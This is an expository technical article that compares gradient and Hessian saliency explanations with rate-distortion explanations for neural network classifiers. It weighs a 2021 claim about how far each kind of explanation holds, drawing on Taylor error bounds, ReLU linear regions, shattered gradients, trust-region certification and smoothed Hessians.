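# Local gradient and Hessian attributions versus explanations optimised for expected output distortion

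## Background: local attributions and the claim about wider regions

A neural network that labels photographs performs millions of arithmetic steps, too many to follow one by one. Explanation methods instead identify the parts of a photograph that its label depended on. Some of these methods use only derivatives of the network, computed at the photograph itself. A rival approach keeps part of the photograph, fills the rest with random values, and searches for a small part that keeps the output steady on average. In 2021, five researchers who work on the rival approach argued that its explanations hold over a large set of inputs, whereas explanations from derivatives tend to hold only close to the input. Their argument is only a few sentences long, but understanding it requires several definitions.

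### The score and its derivatives

A grey picture of a handwritten digit, 28 pixels by 28, can be written as a vector $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$ with $n = 784$, where each entry is the brightness of one pixel, from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The pixels are the features. A classifier is a function that turns this vector into ten numbers, one per digit, and its prediction is the digit with the largest number. If the prediction is 3, the explanation has to account for the score $f(x)$, which is the number for "3" as a function of the picture. Some authors use the raw number as the score, and others use the probability that the network computes from it. The choice can matter because the probability of "3" also rises when the raw numbers for the other digits fall.

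An attribution assigns each feature a number for how much it matters to the score. A local attribution uses nothing except derivatives of the score at $x$. The simplest one comes straight from the gradient, the vector of first derivatives:

$$\nabla f(x) = \left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_1}, \dots, \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_n}\right).$$

The $i$-th entry of the gradient is the rate at which the score rises as pixel $i$ gets brighter and all the others stay fixed. Its sign and size give the direction and strength of the effect. Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009) proposed using the gradient of the predicted probability to explain a single decision in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*.

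The standard recipe for images comes from Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman's *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013). In a linear score, $w^\top x + b$, a large weight marks an influential pixel. A deep network is far from linear, but near a given image a linear function approximates it, with the entries of the gradient as its weights. So they computed the gradient with one backward pass, took the absolute value at each pixel (for colour images, the largest across the colour channels) and displayed the result as an image, called a saliency map.

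The recipe has a weakness in the same linear case that motivates it. As Fong and Vedaldi (2017) pointed out in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, a linear classifier has the same gradient everywhere, so its saliency map is identical for a 3, a 7 and an empty page. They considered multiplying the picture, pixel by pixel, by a vector of ones and finding the rate at which the score changes with each entry of that vector. This gives $\nabla f(x) \odot x$, where $\odot$ means multiplication entry by entry. This version depends on the picture, but it is still a derivative at a single point and so still a local attribution.

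The gradient itself changes as the picture changes. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives, $H_{ij} = \partial^2 f / \partial x_i \partial x_j$, and its entry for pixels $i$ and $j$ is the rate at which the influence of one changes as the other gets brighter. For the digit it has 614,656 entries. Gradient and Hessian together give the second-order Taylor approximation, which estimates the score after a change $\delta$ to the picture:

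$$f(x + \delta) \approx f(x) + \nabla f(x)^\top \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\, \delta^\top H(x)\, \delta.$$

If the score is smooth enough, the error of this estimate shrinks faster than the square of the size of $\delta$ as $\delta$ goes to zero. This limit alone does not bound the error for any particular $\delta$, such as one that blackens a quarter of the picture.

One way to get an explanation from a Hessian is to take the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, which is the direction of strongest curvature. Baehrens and colleagues used this for inputs where the gradient vanishes. Their example has three clusters of points in a horizontal row, with the middle cluster in a different class from its neighbours. The probability of the middle cluster's class peaks at the cluster's centre, so the gradient there is zero. The eigenvector still points along the row and identifies the horizontal coordinate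 as the relevant one. It doesn't give that relevance a sign, because moving either left or right leads out of the class.

Singla, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation*, used the Hessian to choose features. They worked with the loss $\ell$, the penalty for a wrong answer in training, instead of the score, and searched for the change to the picture that would raise its Taylor approximation the most:

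$$\max_{\delta}\; \nabla \ell(x)^\top \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H_\ell(x)\,\delta - \lambda_1 \|\delta\|_1 - \lambda_2 \|\delta\|_2^2.$$

Here $H_\ell$ is the Hessian of the loss. The $\lambda_1$ penalty pushes most entries of $\delta$ to zero, and the $\lambda_2$ penalty keeps $\delta$ small overall. The pixels where $\delta$ remains large make up the explanation. Without the Hessian and the $\lambda_1$ penalty, the solution is the gradient multiplied by a constant.

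### Keeping some features and randomising the rest

The rival approach starts from a mask, a vector $s$ with a 1 for every feature that stays and a 0 for every feature that goes. The features with a 1 are the kept features. New values for the others come from a replacement distribution $\mathcal{V}$, which might be random noise of a suitable brightness. A draw $v$ from this distribution gives the altered picture

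$$y = s \odot x + (1 - s) \odot v, \qquad v \sim \mathcal{V}.$$

In the case of the digit, a mask might keep 80 pixels along the pen stroke and fill the remaining 704 with noise. The expected distortion is the average squared change in the score over all such fillings:

$$D(s) = \mathbb{E}_{v \sim \mathcal{V}}\big[(f(x) - f(y))^2\big].$$

Macdonald, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions*, built their definition of relevance on this quantity (with a factor of one half, which has no bearing on which mask is best). A set of features is relevant, on their account, if the score stays nearly constant on average when everything else is random. Keeping all 784 pixels gives zero distortion and explains nothing, so the number of kept features has to count against a mask. One can look for the smallest set that keeps the distortion under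 a limit, or fix a budget of $\ell$ features and look for the set with the lowest distortion:

$$\min_{s \in \{0,1\}^n} D(s) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|s\|_0 \le \ell,$$

where $\|s\|_0$ is the number of ones in the mask. Either way the result is a rate-distortion explanation, or RDE. The name comes from the theory of lossy compression: the kept features play the part of a compressed file, and the distortion measures how badly the file reproduces the original score. In practice a computer finds the mask only approximately, by gradient descent on entries between 0 and 1.

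### The claim of 2021

Kolek, Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Black-box Model Decisions*, generalised the method from pixels to other descriptions of a signal, such as the frequencies in a sound. Directly after their definition of the mask they added a geometric remark. Hold the kept features of $x$ fixed, and let the others take every value that the replacement distribution can produce. The resulting inputs form a set:

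$$R(s) = \{\, s \odot x + (1 - s) \odot v \;:\; v \in \operatorname{supp} \mathcal{V} \,\}.$$

The authors call this set a subspace. "Stable set" is a more convenient name, although any mask defines such a set and the model may not be stable on it. With 80 pixels of the digit kept, the set has 704 dimensions, and most images in it look nothing like the original.

They reasoned that the model will act similarly across this set because the expected distortion is low, and so RDE "directly optimizes towards a subspace that is stable". If someone instead picked the mask using the gradient and the Hessian, "only a local neighborhood around x would tend to be stable". They attributed this to the local nature of the two derivatives.

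Kolek and colleagues gave no proof of this remark, and they did not test the comparison in any of the paper's experiments, which cover images, audio and radio maps of cities. They also did not specify how to choose a mask from a gradient and a Hessian, although there are several methods, which can give different masks. The remark fits a broader complaint in the paper that explanations which depend only on a small neighbourhood of the input offer limited insight. They left the remark unchanged when the paper became a book chapter in 2022.

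The closest thing to an illustration is in a companion paper from the same month, Kolek, Nguyen and colleagues' *Cartoon Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021), which applies RDE to the wavelet coefficients of an image (numbers that describe it as patterns at different scales). The paper states that finding the mask takes non-local information about the model, and shows why with a drawing of a toy classifier. The classifier's input is a point in the plane, described by its angle and its distance from the origin. RDE keeps the angle and randomises the distance, which barely changes the output. A local rule could instead choose what to randomise by the lowest eigenvalue of the Hessian of the distortion, which gives the direction in which the output looks flattest at the point itself. This rule randomises the angle, but the distortion is large further out along that direction. Because the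 classifier is hypothetical, the example shows that local information can pick the wrong feature, but not how often this happens in networks people train.

### Three things "matters" can mean

The remark is hard to judge partly because "matters" can mean several things. A person who asks which pixels matter may want to know how a tiny change to a pixel affects the score, how a large change such as deleting the pixel affects it, or which pixels suffice to keep the output the same however the others change.

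A score with two pixels is enough to show that sensitivity to small changes, the effect of deletion, and sufficiency can differ. Let $f(x) = \min(1, x_1 + x_2)$, and let both pixels be fully bright, so that their sum is 2 and the score is at its maximum of 1. Slightly dimming one or both pixels does not change the score, so the gradient and every entry of the Hessian are zero. (Baehrens and colleagues conceded that neither derivative yields a meaningful explanation in flat regions.) Blackening one pixel completely also leaves the score at 1, but blackening both reduces it to 0. Either pixel alone is sufficient, because if it stays fully bright, the score remains 1 for any brightness of the other from 0 to 1, and the expected distortion is exactly zero. If neither pixel is kept and both are drawn uniformly at random, the expected distortion is 1/12.

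The gradient can also overstate how much a pixel affects the score over a wider region. With $f(x) = x_1 + 0.01 \sin(1000\,x_2)$ at the point $(1, 0)$, the gradient is $(1, 10)$, so a saliency map would show the second pixel as ten times as important as the first. Yet no change to the second pixel can move the score by more than 0.01.

Simonyan and colleagues interpret their map as marking the pixels that need to change least to affect the score most. Fong and Vedaldi separated the other two meanings into a deletion game, where the goal is to find the smallest region whose removal makes the score drop sharply, and a preservation game, where the goal is to find the smallest region that keeps the score high on its own. RDE is like the preservation game because it is designed to find a sufficient region. When Kolek and colleagues compared RDE with the gradient and the Hessian, which are designed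 for tiny changes, they measured how stable the output stays while the other features vary, which is a test of sufficiency.

This matters in practice to people who rely on explanations. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, observed that people tend to ask for explanations when test-set accuracy leaves out something they care about. One of his examples is a model that predicted a lower risk of death from pneumonia for patients with asthma, because those patients had received more aggressive treatment in the training data. A doctor who wants to use such a model for triage needs to know what it would predict for the same patient without asthma. Asthma is a yes-or-no feature, so this means changing the input from 1 to 0, and the derivative at 1 may be a poor guide to the effect of that change. Lipton also warned that a saliency map is only a local explanation, and that moving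 a single pixel may produce a very different map.

Heat maps that don't come from a plain gradient can also mislead in this way. When Fong and Vedaldi obscured the rear bumper in a photograph of a truck, the network's probability for "truck" rose from 0.717 to 0.850. Another method, which passes a signal backwards through the network, had highlighted that bumper, so a reader would naturally take it as evidence for "truck".

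Work on language models also uses gradients, which describe small changes, to estimate the effects of large ones. *A direction can be interpretable, causal, and predictive*, a post on the forum LessWrong, discusses attribution patching, a popular shortcut for finding which internal activations (the intermediate numbers a network computes) affect the output. The direct method replaces an activation with a different value, runs the model again and measures the change in output. Attribution patching skips the rerun and estimates that change from the gradient. If the replacement changes the activation a lot, the estimate is only as accurate as the linear approximation over that whole distance.

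## How far a gradient describes the model around an input

To predict the effect of a large change from a gradient, one has to treat the slope at the input as if it held the whole way. The error of the prediction is the gap between the real slope and this assumed one, added up along the straight path from $x$ to $x + \delta$:

$$f(x+\delta) - f(x) - \nabla f(x)^\top \delta = \int_0^1 \big(\nabla f(x + t\delta) - \nabla f(x)\big)^\top \delta \; dt.$$

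So the reach of a gradient depends on how quickly the gradient itself changes as the input moves.

### Curvature and the error bound

Suppose the score is smooth, and no eigenvalue of its Hessian exceeds $M$ in absolute value anywhere on the path. Then a fraction $t$ of the way along, the gradient has changed by at most $M t \|\delta\|$, where $\|\delta\|$ is the length of the change. Putting this into the integral gives the Taylor error bound:

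$$\big| f(x+\delta) - f(x) - \nabla f(x)^\top \delta \big| \le \frac{M}{2} \|\delta\|^2.$$

The error is therefore guaranteed to be at most $\varepsilon$ within a radius of $\sqrt{2\varepsilon / M}$. If the score is a probability and an error of 0.05 is acceptable, the radius is 0.32 when $M = 1$ and 0.032 when $M = 100$. Blackening 50 fully bright pixels of the handwritten digit moves the input a distance of $\sqrt{50}$, about 7.1, so the bound guarantees an error of at most 0.05 only if $M$ is at most 0.002.

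The guarantee is weaker still if every pixel can change at once. If each of $n$ pixel values can move by up to $w$, the input can move a distance of up to $w\sqrt{n}$. This is $28w$ for the digit and $388w$ for a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, so $w$ must be 28 or 388 times smaller than the radius for the guarantee to cover every such change. This is the worst case. A score can curve sharply in one direction and hardly at all in others, and the gradient stays accurate much further along the flat directions. But $M$ has to bound the curvature along the whole path, and the curvature at $x$ alone does not determine that bound.

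### A ripple that dominates the gradient

The earlier example $f(x) = x_1 + 0.01 \sin(1000\,x_2)$, with its gradient of $(1, 10)$ at $(1, 0)$, shows how badly this can go. The slope in $x_2$ is $10\cos(1000\,x_2)$, which swings between 10 and −10 as $x_2$ changes. The second derivative in $x_2$ is $-10{,}000 \sin(1000\,x_2)$. It is zero at the point itself, but its size reaches 10,000 less than 0.002 away. With $M = 10{,}000$, the bound guarantees an error below 0.005 only within a radius of 0.001. Further out, the prediction has nothing to do with the score:

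| Change in $x_2$ | Predicted change in score | Actual change in score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.0084 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | −0.0054 |
| 0.1 | 1 | −0.0051 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.0083 |

Lowering $x_1$ from 1 to 0, by contrast, lowers the score by exactly 1, as the gradient predicts. The largest effect $x_2$ can have between 0 and 1 is therefore only a hundredth of the largest effect $x_1$ can have. Adding the Hessian would not help, because all its entries are zero at $(1, 0)$. An RDE limited to one feature would correctly keep $x_1$, because randomising $x_2$ uniformly gives an expected distortion of about 0.00005, while randomising $x_1$ uniformly gives 1/3.

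*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) proves that the mere possibility of such ripples is enough to make gradients uninformative. Suppose a user knows that the model belongs to some class of functions and has seen its prediction at $x$. An explanation is informative if it narrows down what the model might predict on a random sample of other inputs. If the class contains only linear functions, the gradient is as informative as possible, because the gradient and the prediction at $x$ together determine the whole function. If the class also contains every differentiable function that stays within some tiny distance of a linear one, the gradient doesn't narrow down the predictions at all. The proof takes any function in the class and any finite sample of other inputs, and bends the function in a neighbourhood of $x$ so small that it contains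 none of the sample. This can give the gradient at $x$ any value without changing the predictions on the sample.

The same argument applies to the class of all differentiable functions and to the class of all polynomials. It applies even if the size of the gradient has a known limit. Gradients become informative again if there is also a limit on how fast they change, meaning a constant $\beta$ with $\|\nabla f(x) - \nabla f(y)\| \le \beta \|x - y\|$ for all inputs $x$ and $y$. This $\beta$ takes the place of $M$ in the Taylor bound.

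An explanation counts as informative even if it constrains the model only in a minute region around $x$, but methods that look at a larger region can still fail this low standard. Günther and colleagues considered anchors, which are rules that specify a box of inputs and the share of them that receive the same label as $x$. If the model may be a decision tree of any depth, an anchor is uninformative unless that share is 100%.

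These theorems are about what a user can conclude from knowing only the class. For a particular trained network, researchers can measure how fast the gradient changes.

### Linear pieces

Many networks use ReLU neurons, which output zero when their input is negative (off) and pass the input on unchanged when it is positive (on). As long as no neuron switches, every step of the computation is linear, so the raw score is a linear function of the picture. The space of possible pictures therefore divides into pieces with flat sides, and the network computes a different linear function on each. Inside a piece, the gradient predicts the raw score exactly, although a probability computed from the raw scores still curves. At a border, one neuron switches, and the gradient can jump but the score does not.

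Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, give a formula for the distance from an input to the nearest border:

$$\min_{z} \frac{|z(x)|}{\|\nabla z(x)\|},$$

where $z$ runs over the neurons and $z(x)$ is the input that the neuron receives, including its bias. A border is close if some neuron is near its switching point or responds steeply to the picture. They trained fully connected networks on handwritten digits and computed the average distance for 10,000 random points at various stages. Throughout training it stayed between roughly 0.4 and 1.5 divided by the number of neurons. For a network with three layers of 64 neurons, that is between 0.002 and 0.008.

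Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2019), in *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks*, found even smaller distances. Their four-layer network classified 98% of test digits correctly. The median distance from a test digit to the nearest border was 0.0006, and the largest among 10,000 digits was 0.0091. No two of these digits lay in the same piece. They also measured distance as the sum of the absolute changes to all pixels. By this measure, changing a single pixel is always enough to reach the nearest border, and the median distance was 0.0053. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, one grey level in an ordinary image file is 1/255, or 0.0039, so changing one pixel of the median digit by less than two grey levels can reach a border. Blackening 50 bright pixels moves the input more than ten thousand times the median distance of 0.0006.

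The gradient is guaranteed to be exact only within its linear piece, but it can remain a good approximation well beyond it. For example, suppose we replace the curve $x^2/2$ between 0 and 1 with 1,000 straight segments, each 0.001 wide. The slope changes by only 0.001 at each border, so the slope at zero predicts the height to within about 0.005 as far out as $x = 0.1$, a hundred pieces away. A network with many tiny pieces can be nearly linear over a long distance or very jagged, depending on how much the gradient jumps at each border and whether the jumps cancel.

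There are also fewer borders between pieces than there could be. Hanin and Rolnick counted the pieces along lines through random training digits and found about as many pieces as neurons, both before and after training. In principle, the number of pieces a line crosses could grow exponentially with the number of neurons.

Training also affects how far the borders lie from the data. Lee and colleagues added a penalty to training that pushes the borders away from the training images. The median distance rose from 0.0006 to 0.0092 with no loss of accuracy, and to 0.0297 with a loss of one percentage point. *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (2018) takes a similar approach, because the pieces in normally trained networks are too small to give any useful guarantee. Patel and Montúfar (2024), in *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*,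 trained networks for a long time and replicated an earlier finding that the number of pieces near the data drops late in training, at the same time as the network becomes more robust to small malicious changes. They also proved that the density of borders near the data limits how much the network's output varies there.

Larger pieces do not always make gradients much steadier. Lee and colleagues tried their penalty on an 18-layer network for colour photographs, where computing exact distances would have taken too much computation. They therefore drew random images from a box around each test photograph and measured how much the gradient changed, summed over some 270,000 input values. The median change was 777 with ordinary training and 732 with the penalty, a reduction of 6%. This is small next to the fifteenfold gain in distance on digits, although they had to use an approximate version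 of the penalty for the larger network.

The distance over which a gradient stays accurate is separate from the model's vulnerability to adversarial examples, which are tiny changes to an input that flip the prediction. A gradient can be very large and still be constant over a wide region. Small changes can then flip the label, and the gradient correctly predicts that they will.

### Shattered gradients

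In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) measured how the gradient varies from one input to the next. They built ReLU networks with a single number as input and 200 neurons per layer, gave them random weights, and computed the gradient at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. With one hidden layer, the gradient resembled a random walk, so neighbouring inputs had similar gradients. With 24 layers, it looked like white noise, and the gradient at one input did not help predict the gradient at the next, only 0.016 away.

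They explain this by counting paths through the network. The gradient is a sum over the paths whose neurons are all on. In a random network, about half the neurons in each layer are on for a typical input, and about a quarter are on for both of two typical inputs. So each extra layer halves the share of one input's active paths that are also active for the other. After $L$ layers, the correlation between the two gradients is $1/2^L$, which is less than one in ten million for 24 layers.

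Modern image networks usually have skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output. With these and the usual rescaling of activations, the correlation falls only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{L}$, where $L$ is the number of layers. For 100 layers, the theory gives a correlation of 0.7 if each layer adds only a tenth of its output to the running sum, and 0.1 if it adds all of it.

The theory covers networks before training. Balduzzi and colleagues expected shattering to lessen as a network learns, but left open how shattering and training interact. Their result is therefore a reason to doubt the gradients of deep networks without skip connections, but much weaker evidence about trained networks with modern designs. Gradients do still seem somewhat unsteady in practice. *Playing the network backward* (2026) compares how much different explanations change when the input changes slightly.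 Plain gradients had an average sensitivity of 1.07, compared with about 0.6 for SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input.

### Searching for a trust region

One can also skip the theory, take an explanation as given, and test how far from the input it still works. This is the approach of Dhurandhar, Haldar and colleagues (2024), in *Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification*. Let $g(x)$ be the model's output and $e_{x_0}(x)$ the output that the explanation of $x_0$ predicts for another input $x$. If the explanation is a list of weights, for example, $e_{x_0}(x)$ is the weighted sum of the features of $x$. They define fidelity as

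$$h(x) = 1 - |g(x) - e_{x_0}(x)|$$

and look for the largest half-width $w$ such that the fidelity is at least some threshold $\theta$ at every point of the box $[x_0 - w,\, x_0 + w]$. This box is the trust region. In most of their experiments $\theta$ is 0.75, so the explanation may be off by up to 0.25.

In the ripple example, the tangent at $(1, 0)$ gives an explanation with weights $(1, 10)$. It is exact at that point, but its error reaches 0.25 once $x_2$ has moved by 0.024, so that is the half-width of its trust region. An explanation with weights $(1, 0)$ is never off by more than 0.01, so its trust region is unbounded.

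For a real model nobody can check every point in a box, so the algorithm, called Ecertify, samples. It starts with some box and looks for a point where the fidelity is below the threshold. If it finds none, it tries a larger box, and otherwise a smaller one. It skips the part of a new box that it has already certified. Each box gets a budget of $Q$ queries to the model, and there are three strategies for spending them:

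- Uniform sampling scatters all the points at random over the box.
- Uniform incremental sampling works in rounds. It picks 2 random centres, then 4, then 8 and so on, and in each round it divides the queries equally among small clouds of points around the centres.
- Adaptive incremental sampling also begins with random centres. After a few queries around each, it drops the half with the better fidelity and concentrates on the rest, repeating this until one centre remains or a violation turns up.

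The risk is that the search misses a violation and certifies a box that is too large. Let $h^*$ be the true lowest fidelity in the box and $\hat{h}$ the lowest that the search has found. For uniform sampling within one region, Dhurandhar and colleagues prove that

$$P\big[\hat{h} - h^* \le \varepsilon\big] \;\ge\; 1 - e^{-Q\,F(h^* + \varepsilon)},$$

where $F(h^* + \varepsilon)$ is the share of the region in which the fidelity is within $\varepsilon$ of the worst value. The guarantees for the other strategies have the same form, with $F$ measured around the best centre and $Q$ replaced by the number of queries spent there.

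The strength of this guarantee depends on $F$. If one point in a thousand is nearly as bad as the worst, the probability that 10,000 queries miss all such points is at most 0.00005. If only one point in a million is that bad, the guaranteed probability of finding one is just 1%. $F$ is unknown and is estimated from the fidelities that the search has sampled, so the estimate cannot account for a small pocket of bad inputs that the search never came near.

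There is a shortcut when the model's output changes by at most $l$ per unit of distance. An explanation with weight vector $\alpha$ is then certain to be within the allowed error up to a distance of

$$\frac{1 - \theta}{\|\alpha\| + l},$$

without any queries. For the tangent of the ripple function this gives 0.012, about half of the real reach along $x_2$.

One test of whether the search finds the right width uses a model whose output near the origin is in effect the sum of its $d$ features, and an explanation that gives every feature a weight of 0.75 instead of 1. At a corner of a box with half-width $w$, the errors add up to $0.25\,dw$, so the correct half-width is $1/d$. With 10,000 features and 10,000 queries per box, the three strategies returned half-widths between 0.000089 and 0.000094; the correct value is 0.0001. They took from 5 seconds to about 2 minutes, while a general-purpose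 optimiser adapted to the same task took 73 minutes.

Random sampling alone can hardly explain this accuracy. With 1,000 features, a box ten times too wide contains violations only towards two opposite corners, and 10,000 uniform draws have less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of hitting one. The search probably does well because of its rule for shrinking a box. When it finds a violating point, it takes that point's smallest coordinate outside the last certified box as the new upper limit, and for a random point in $d$ dimensions the smallest coordinate is about $1/d$ of the half-width. When Dhurandhar and colleagues used the average or the largest coordinate instead, the search overestimated the width in high dimensions. This is a reason for caution about the widths it reports for photographs, where nobody knows the correct width.

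The experiments on real data compared two popular methods, LIME and SHAP, on data that included photographs, medical records and credit applications. LIME fits a simple linear model to the outputs for random variations of the input, and SHAP averages the effect of adding a feature to different sets of other features. LIME's explanations typically held over much larger boxes than SHAP's, but they were less accurate at the input itself, where SHAP usually has a fidelity of 1. The tangent and the flat line in the ripple example show the same trade-off. For one credit applicant, LIME had a fidelity of 0.87 and named the average age of the applicant's accounts and the number of satisfactory ones as important. SHAP named an external risk score, and its explanation held over a smaller box. For another applicant, LIME's fidelity was below 0.75 even at the input, so it had no trust region, while SHAP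 had one. The experiments did not include plain gradients, so they did not measure how far a saliency map holds.

On the credit data, explanations for applicants inside a certified box were more similar to the certified explanation than those for applicants outside it. They shared on average 85% of their top five features with it, compared with 77% for those outside. But few real applicants fall inside a box on every feature. To reuse explanations, Dhurandhar and colleagues counted an applicant as covered if the 60% of features that LIME ranked highest lay within the box. This saved about 80% of the queries. When they required 80% of the features, the boxes covered almost no other applicants.

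### Accuracy near the input and further away

Newer work on LIME-like methods confirms that how well a local model fits depends on where one measures it. In *ABLE* (2025), which fits local linear models to classifiers of tabular data, the local model accounted for up to 91% of the variance in the classifier's output at a radius of 0.2, and for less as the radius grew. In an experiment in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026), by contrast, a simple model imitated the target markedly worse near the explained input than over the whole neighbourhood. Most of the sampled points lay further out, where the two models agreed more closely, so the overall score did not reflect the poor fit near the explained input. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026), a review, recommends presenting such explanations with a description of the region in which they are valid.

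Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Model Interpretability with Local Attribution over Global Exploration*, doubt that an explanation should cover inputs far from the original. They argue that such inputs are unlike any the network will receive in use, so its gradients there carry no useful information. Their method therefore does all its calculations inside a small box around the input. It scored on average 38% higher than the alternatives on a standard test that adds pixels back in order of importance.

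The objection has some merit against any method that fills most of a picture with noise. But Zhu and colleagues choose the size of their box without measuring where the network's behaviour stops being meaningful. They also let each pixel vary in proportion to its brightness, so a completely black pixel cannot vary at all. On a handwritten digit, the method would therefore never test the effect of adding a stroke to the empty background.

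## What second derivatives add

If the reach of a gradient depends on curvature, an obvious remedy is to include the curvature in the explanation. Sometimes this works perfectly. The score $f(x) = x_1 x_2$ has the gradient $(x_2, x_1)$, which is zero at the point $(0, 0)$, so a saliency map there would be blank. The Hessian is

$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The zeros on the diagonal, together with the zero gradient, mean that changing one feature alone has no effect. The off-diagonal 1s mean that the features interact. Raising both raises the score, and moving them in opposite directions lowers it. The second-order Taylor approximation at $(0,0)$ is $\delta_1 \delta_2$, which equals the score at any distance because the Hessian is constant.

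These derivatives are also enough to choose a good mask. If $x_1$ stays at 0, the approximation predicts a score of 0 whatever the value of $x_2$, so the expected distortion is zero. Derivatives at one point can describe a function everywhere if the Hessian changes little from place to place. The local nature of the two derivatives, which Kolek and colleagues gave as the reason for the short reach of such explanations, therefore can't be the whole reason.

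### Where a ReLU network curves

Most image classifiers differ from this product. The raw score of a ReLU network is linear within each piece, so its Hessian is zero inside each piece and undefined on the borders. This holds even for a network that closely approximates $x_1 x_2$. The product equals $\tfrac14(x_1+x_2)^2 - \tfrac14(x_1-x_2)^2$, and a ReLU network can approximate each square with short straight segments, which have no curvature.

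A useful Hessian therefore has to come either from the softmax (which turns raw scores into probabilities) and the loss that depends on those probabilities, or from a smoothed version of the network.

### The Hessian of the loss

Singla and colleagues took the first route and derived an exact formula. On the linear piece around $x$, the raw scores for $c$ classes are $W^\top x + b$, where column $i$ of $W$ is the gradient of the raw score for class $i$. Let $p$ be the vector of probabilities, and let $y$ have a 1 for the predicted class and a 0 for every other. The derivative of the loss with respect to the raw scores is $p - y$, so the chain rule gives

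$$\nabla \ell(x) = W(p - y).$$

Since $W$ is constant on the piece, differentiating again affects only $p$:

$$H_\ell(x) = W\big(\mathrm{diag}(p) - p\,p^\top\big)W^\top.$$

For a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, $H_\ell$ has about 23 billion entries. But the middle matrix in its factorisation is only 1,000 by 1,000 for ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. This made it possible to compute the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of the whole Hessian in about four seconds for a 50-layer network.

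The formula also shows that this Hessian depends only on the probabilities and the gradients of the raw scores at $x$, so it contains little information about the wider region. Two networks that agree on the piece around $x$ have the same loss Hessian there, even if they differ greatly on the next piece.

For confident predictions among many classes, it adds almost nothing even to the gradient. Suppose the predicted class has probability $1 - (c-1)\varepsilon$ and every other class has the same tiny probability $\varepsilon$. If we ignore terms in $\varepsilon^2$, the middle matrix has one eigenvalue of $c\varepsilon$, one of 0, and $c - 2$ of $\varepsilon$. With 1,000 classes, the largest is 1,000 times the next. All the smaller ones together, measured by the root of their summed squares, come to $\varepsilon\sqrt{c-2}$, which is still 32 times less than the largest. So the matrix is nearly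 rank one, meaning that it is close to a multiple of a single vector times its own transpose. That vector is proportional to $p - y$, which $W$ turns into the gradient $g = \nabla \ell(x)$. The result is

$$H_\ell \approx \frac{g\,g^\top}{1 - p_1},$$

where $p_1$ is the probability of the predicted class.

The Hessian $H_\ell$ can be included in the search for the change $\delta$ that most increases the approximate loss. If the penalty that makes $\delta$ sparse is dropped, the solution is $(2\lambda_2 I - H_\ell)^{-1} g$ with the Hessian and $g / (2\lambda_2)$ without it. The weight $\lambda_2$ must exceed half the largest eigenvalue of $H_\ell$, or there is no maximum. If $H_\ell$ is a multiple of $gg^\top$, the first solution is a constant multiple of the second, so the two saliency maps look identical once they are scaled to the same overall brightness.

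The assumption that all other classes are equally likely matters. If a network is confident that a photograph shows a husky, and just two other breeds share the remaining probability equally, the largest eigenvalue of the middle matrix is only three times the next, however confident the network is. With a single rival, the Hessian is exactly a multiple of $gg^\top$ at any confidence. Singla and colleagues left the case of few classes as an open problem, but it follows from their formula that the Hessian never changes the pattern of the map for a ReLU classifier with two classes.

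Their experiments agree with the theorem. They computed both maps for 1,000 random ImageNet photographs with ResNet-50, again without the sparsity penalty, and scaled each pair to the same length. The maps were close when the network was confident and differed considerably when it was not. They saw a similar trend in a network with sigmoid functions, which is not piecewise linear and which the theorem does not cover.

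They conjectured that the second-order map is more faithful for uncertain predictions, but they did not test this and judged the maps' quality only by eye. For confident predictions, a mask based on the second-order map would keep nearly the same pixels as one based on the gradient, so adding this Hessian could not correct a misleading gradient.

### Smoothing the network before differentiating

The simplest way to smooth a ReLU network is to replace each ReLU with a softplus function, $\frac{1}{\beta}\log(1 + e^{\beta t})$, which follows the ReLU closely when $\beta$ is large and rounds off its corner more as $\beta$ shrinks. But softplus smooths each neuron separately, which makes it hard to tell what region of inputs the resulting Hessian describes.

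In 2023, Torop, Masoomi and colleagues, in *SmoothHess*, proposed smoothing the output instead. They average the score over Gaussian noise:

$$h(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\delta}\big[f(x + \delta)\big], \qquad \delta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

The gradient of $h$ is the average gradient over noisy copies of the input, which is what SmoothGrad computes. Averaging the Hessian in the same way would be useless, because every noisy copy has a Hessian of zero. So they extended a result from statistics called Stein's lemma, which gives the Hessian of $h$ from gradients alone:

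$$\nabla^2 h(x) = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}_{\delta}\big[\delta\, \nabla f(x + \delta)^\top\big].$$

Each noisy copy contributes its displacement multiplied by its gradient. If copies with a brighter pixel $i$ tend to have a larger slope in pixel $j$, the entry for $i$ and $j$ is positive. For the product $x_1 x_2$, the formula gives the correct off-diagonal value of 1 for any $\sigma$.

At a corner of a function, the smoothed second derivative depends on the width of the noise, $\sigma$. For $\max(0, t)$ at $t = 0$, it is about $0.4/\sigma$, which is 4 for $\sigma = 0.1$ and 0.4 for $\sigma = 1$. The width therefore has to match the region of interest. In $d$ dimensions, nearly all Gaussian noise lies at a distance of about $\sigma\sqrt{d}$ from the input, so Torop and colleagues set $\sigma = r/\sqrt{d}$ to describe a region of radius $r$. For the handwritten digit and a radius of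 1, $\sigma$ is 0.036, or about nine grey levels per pixel.

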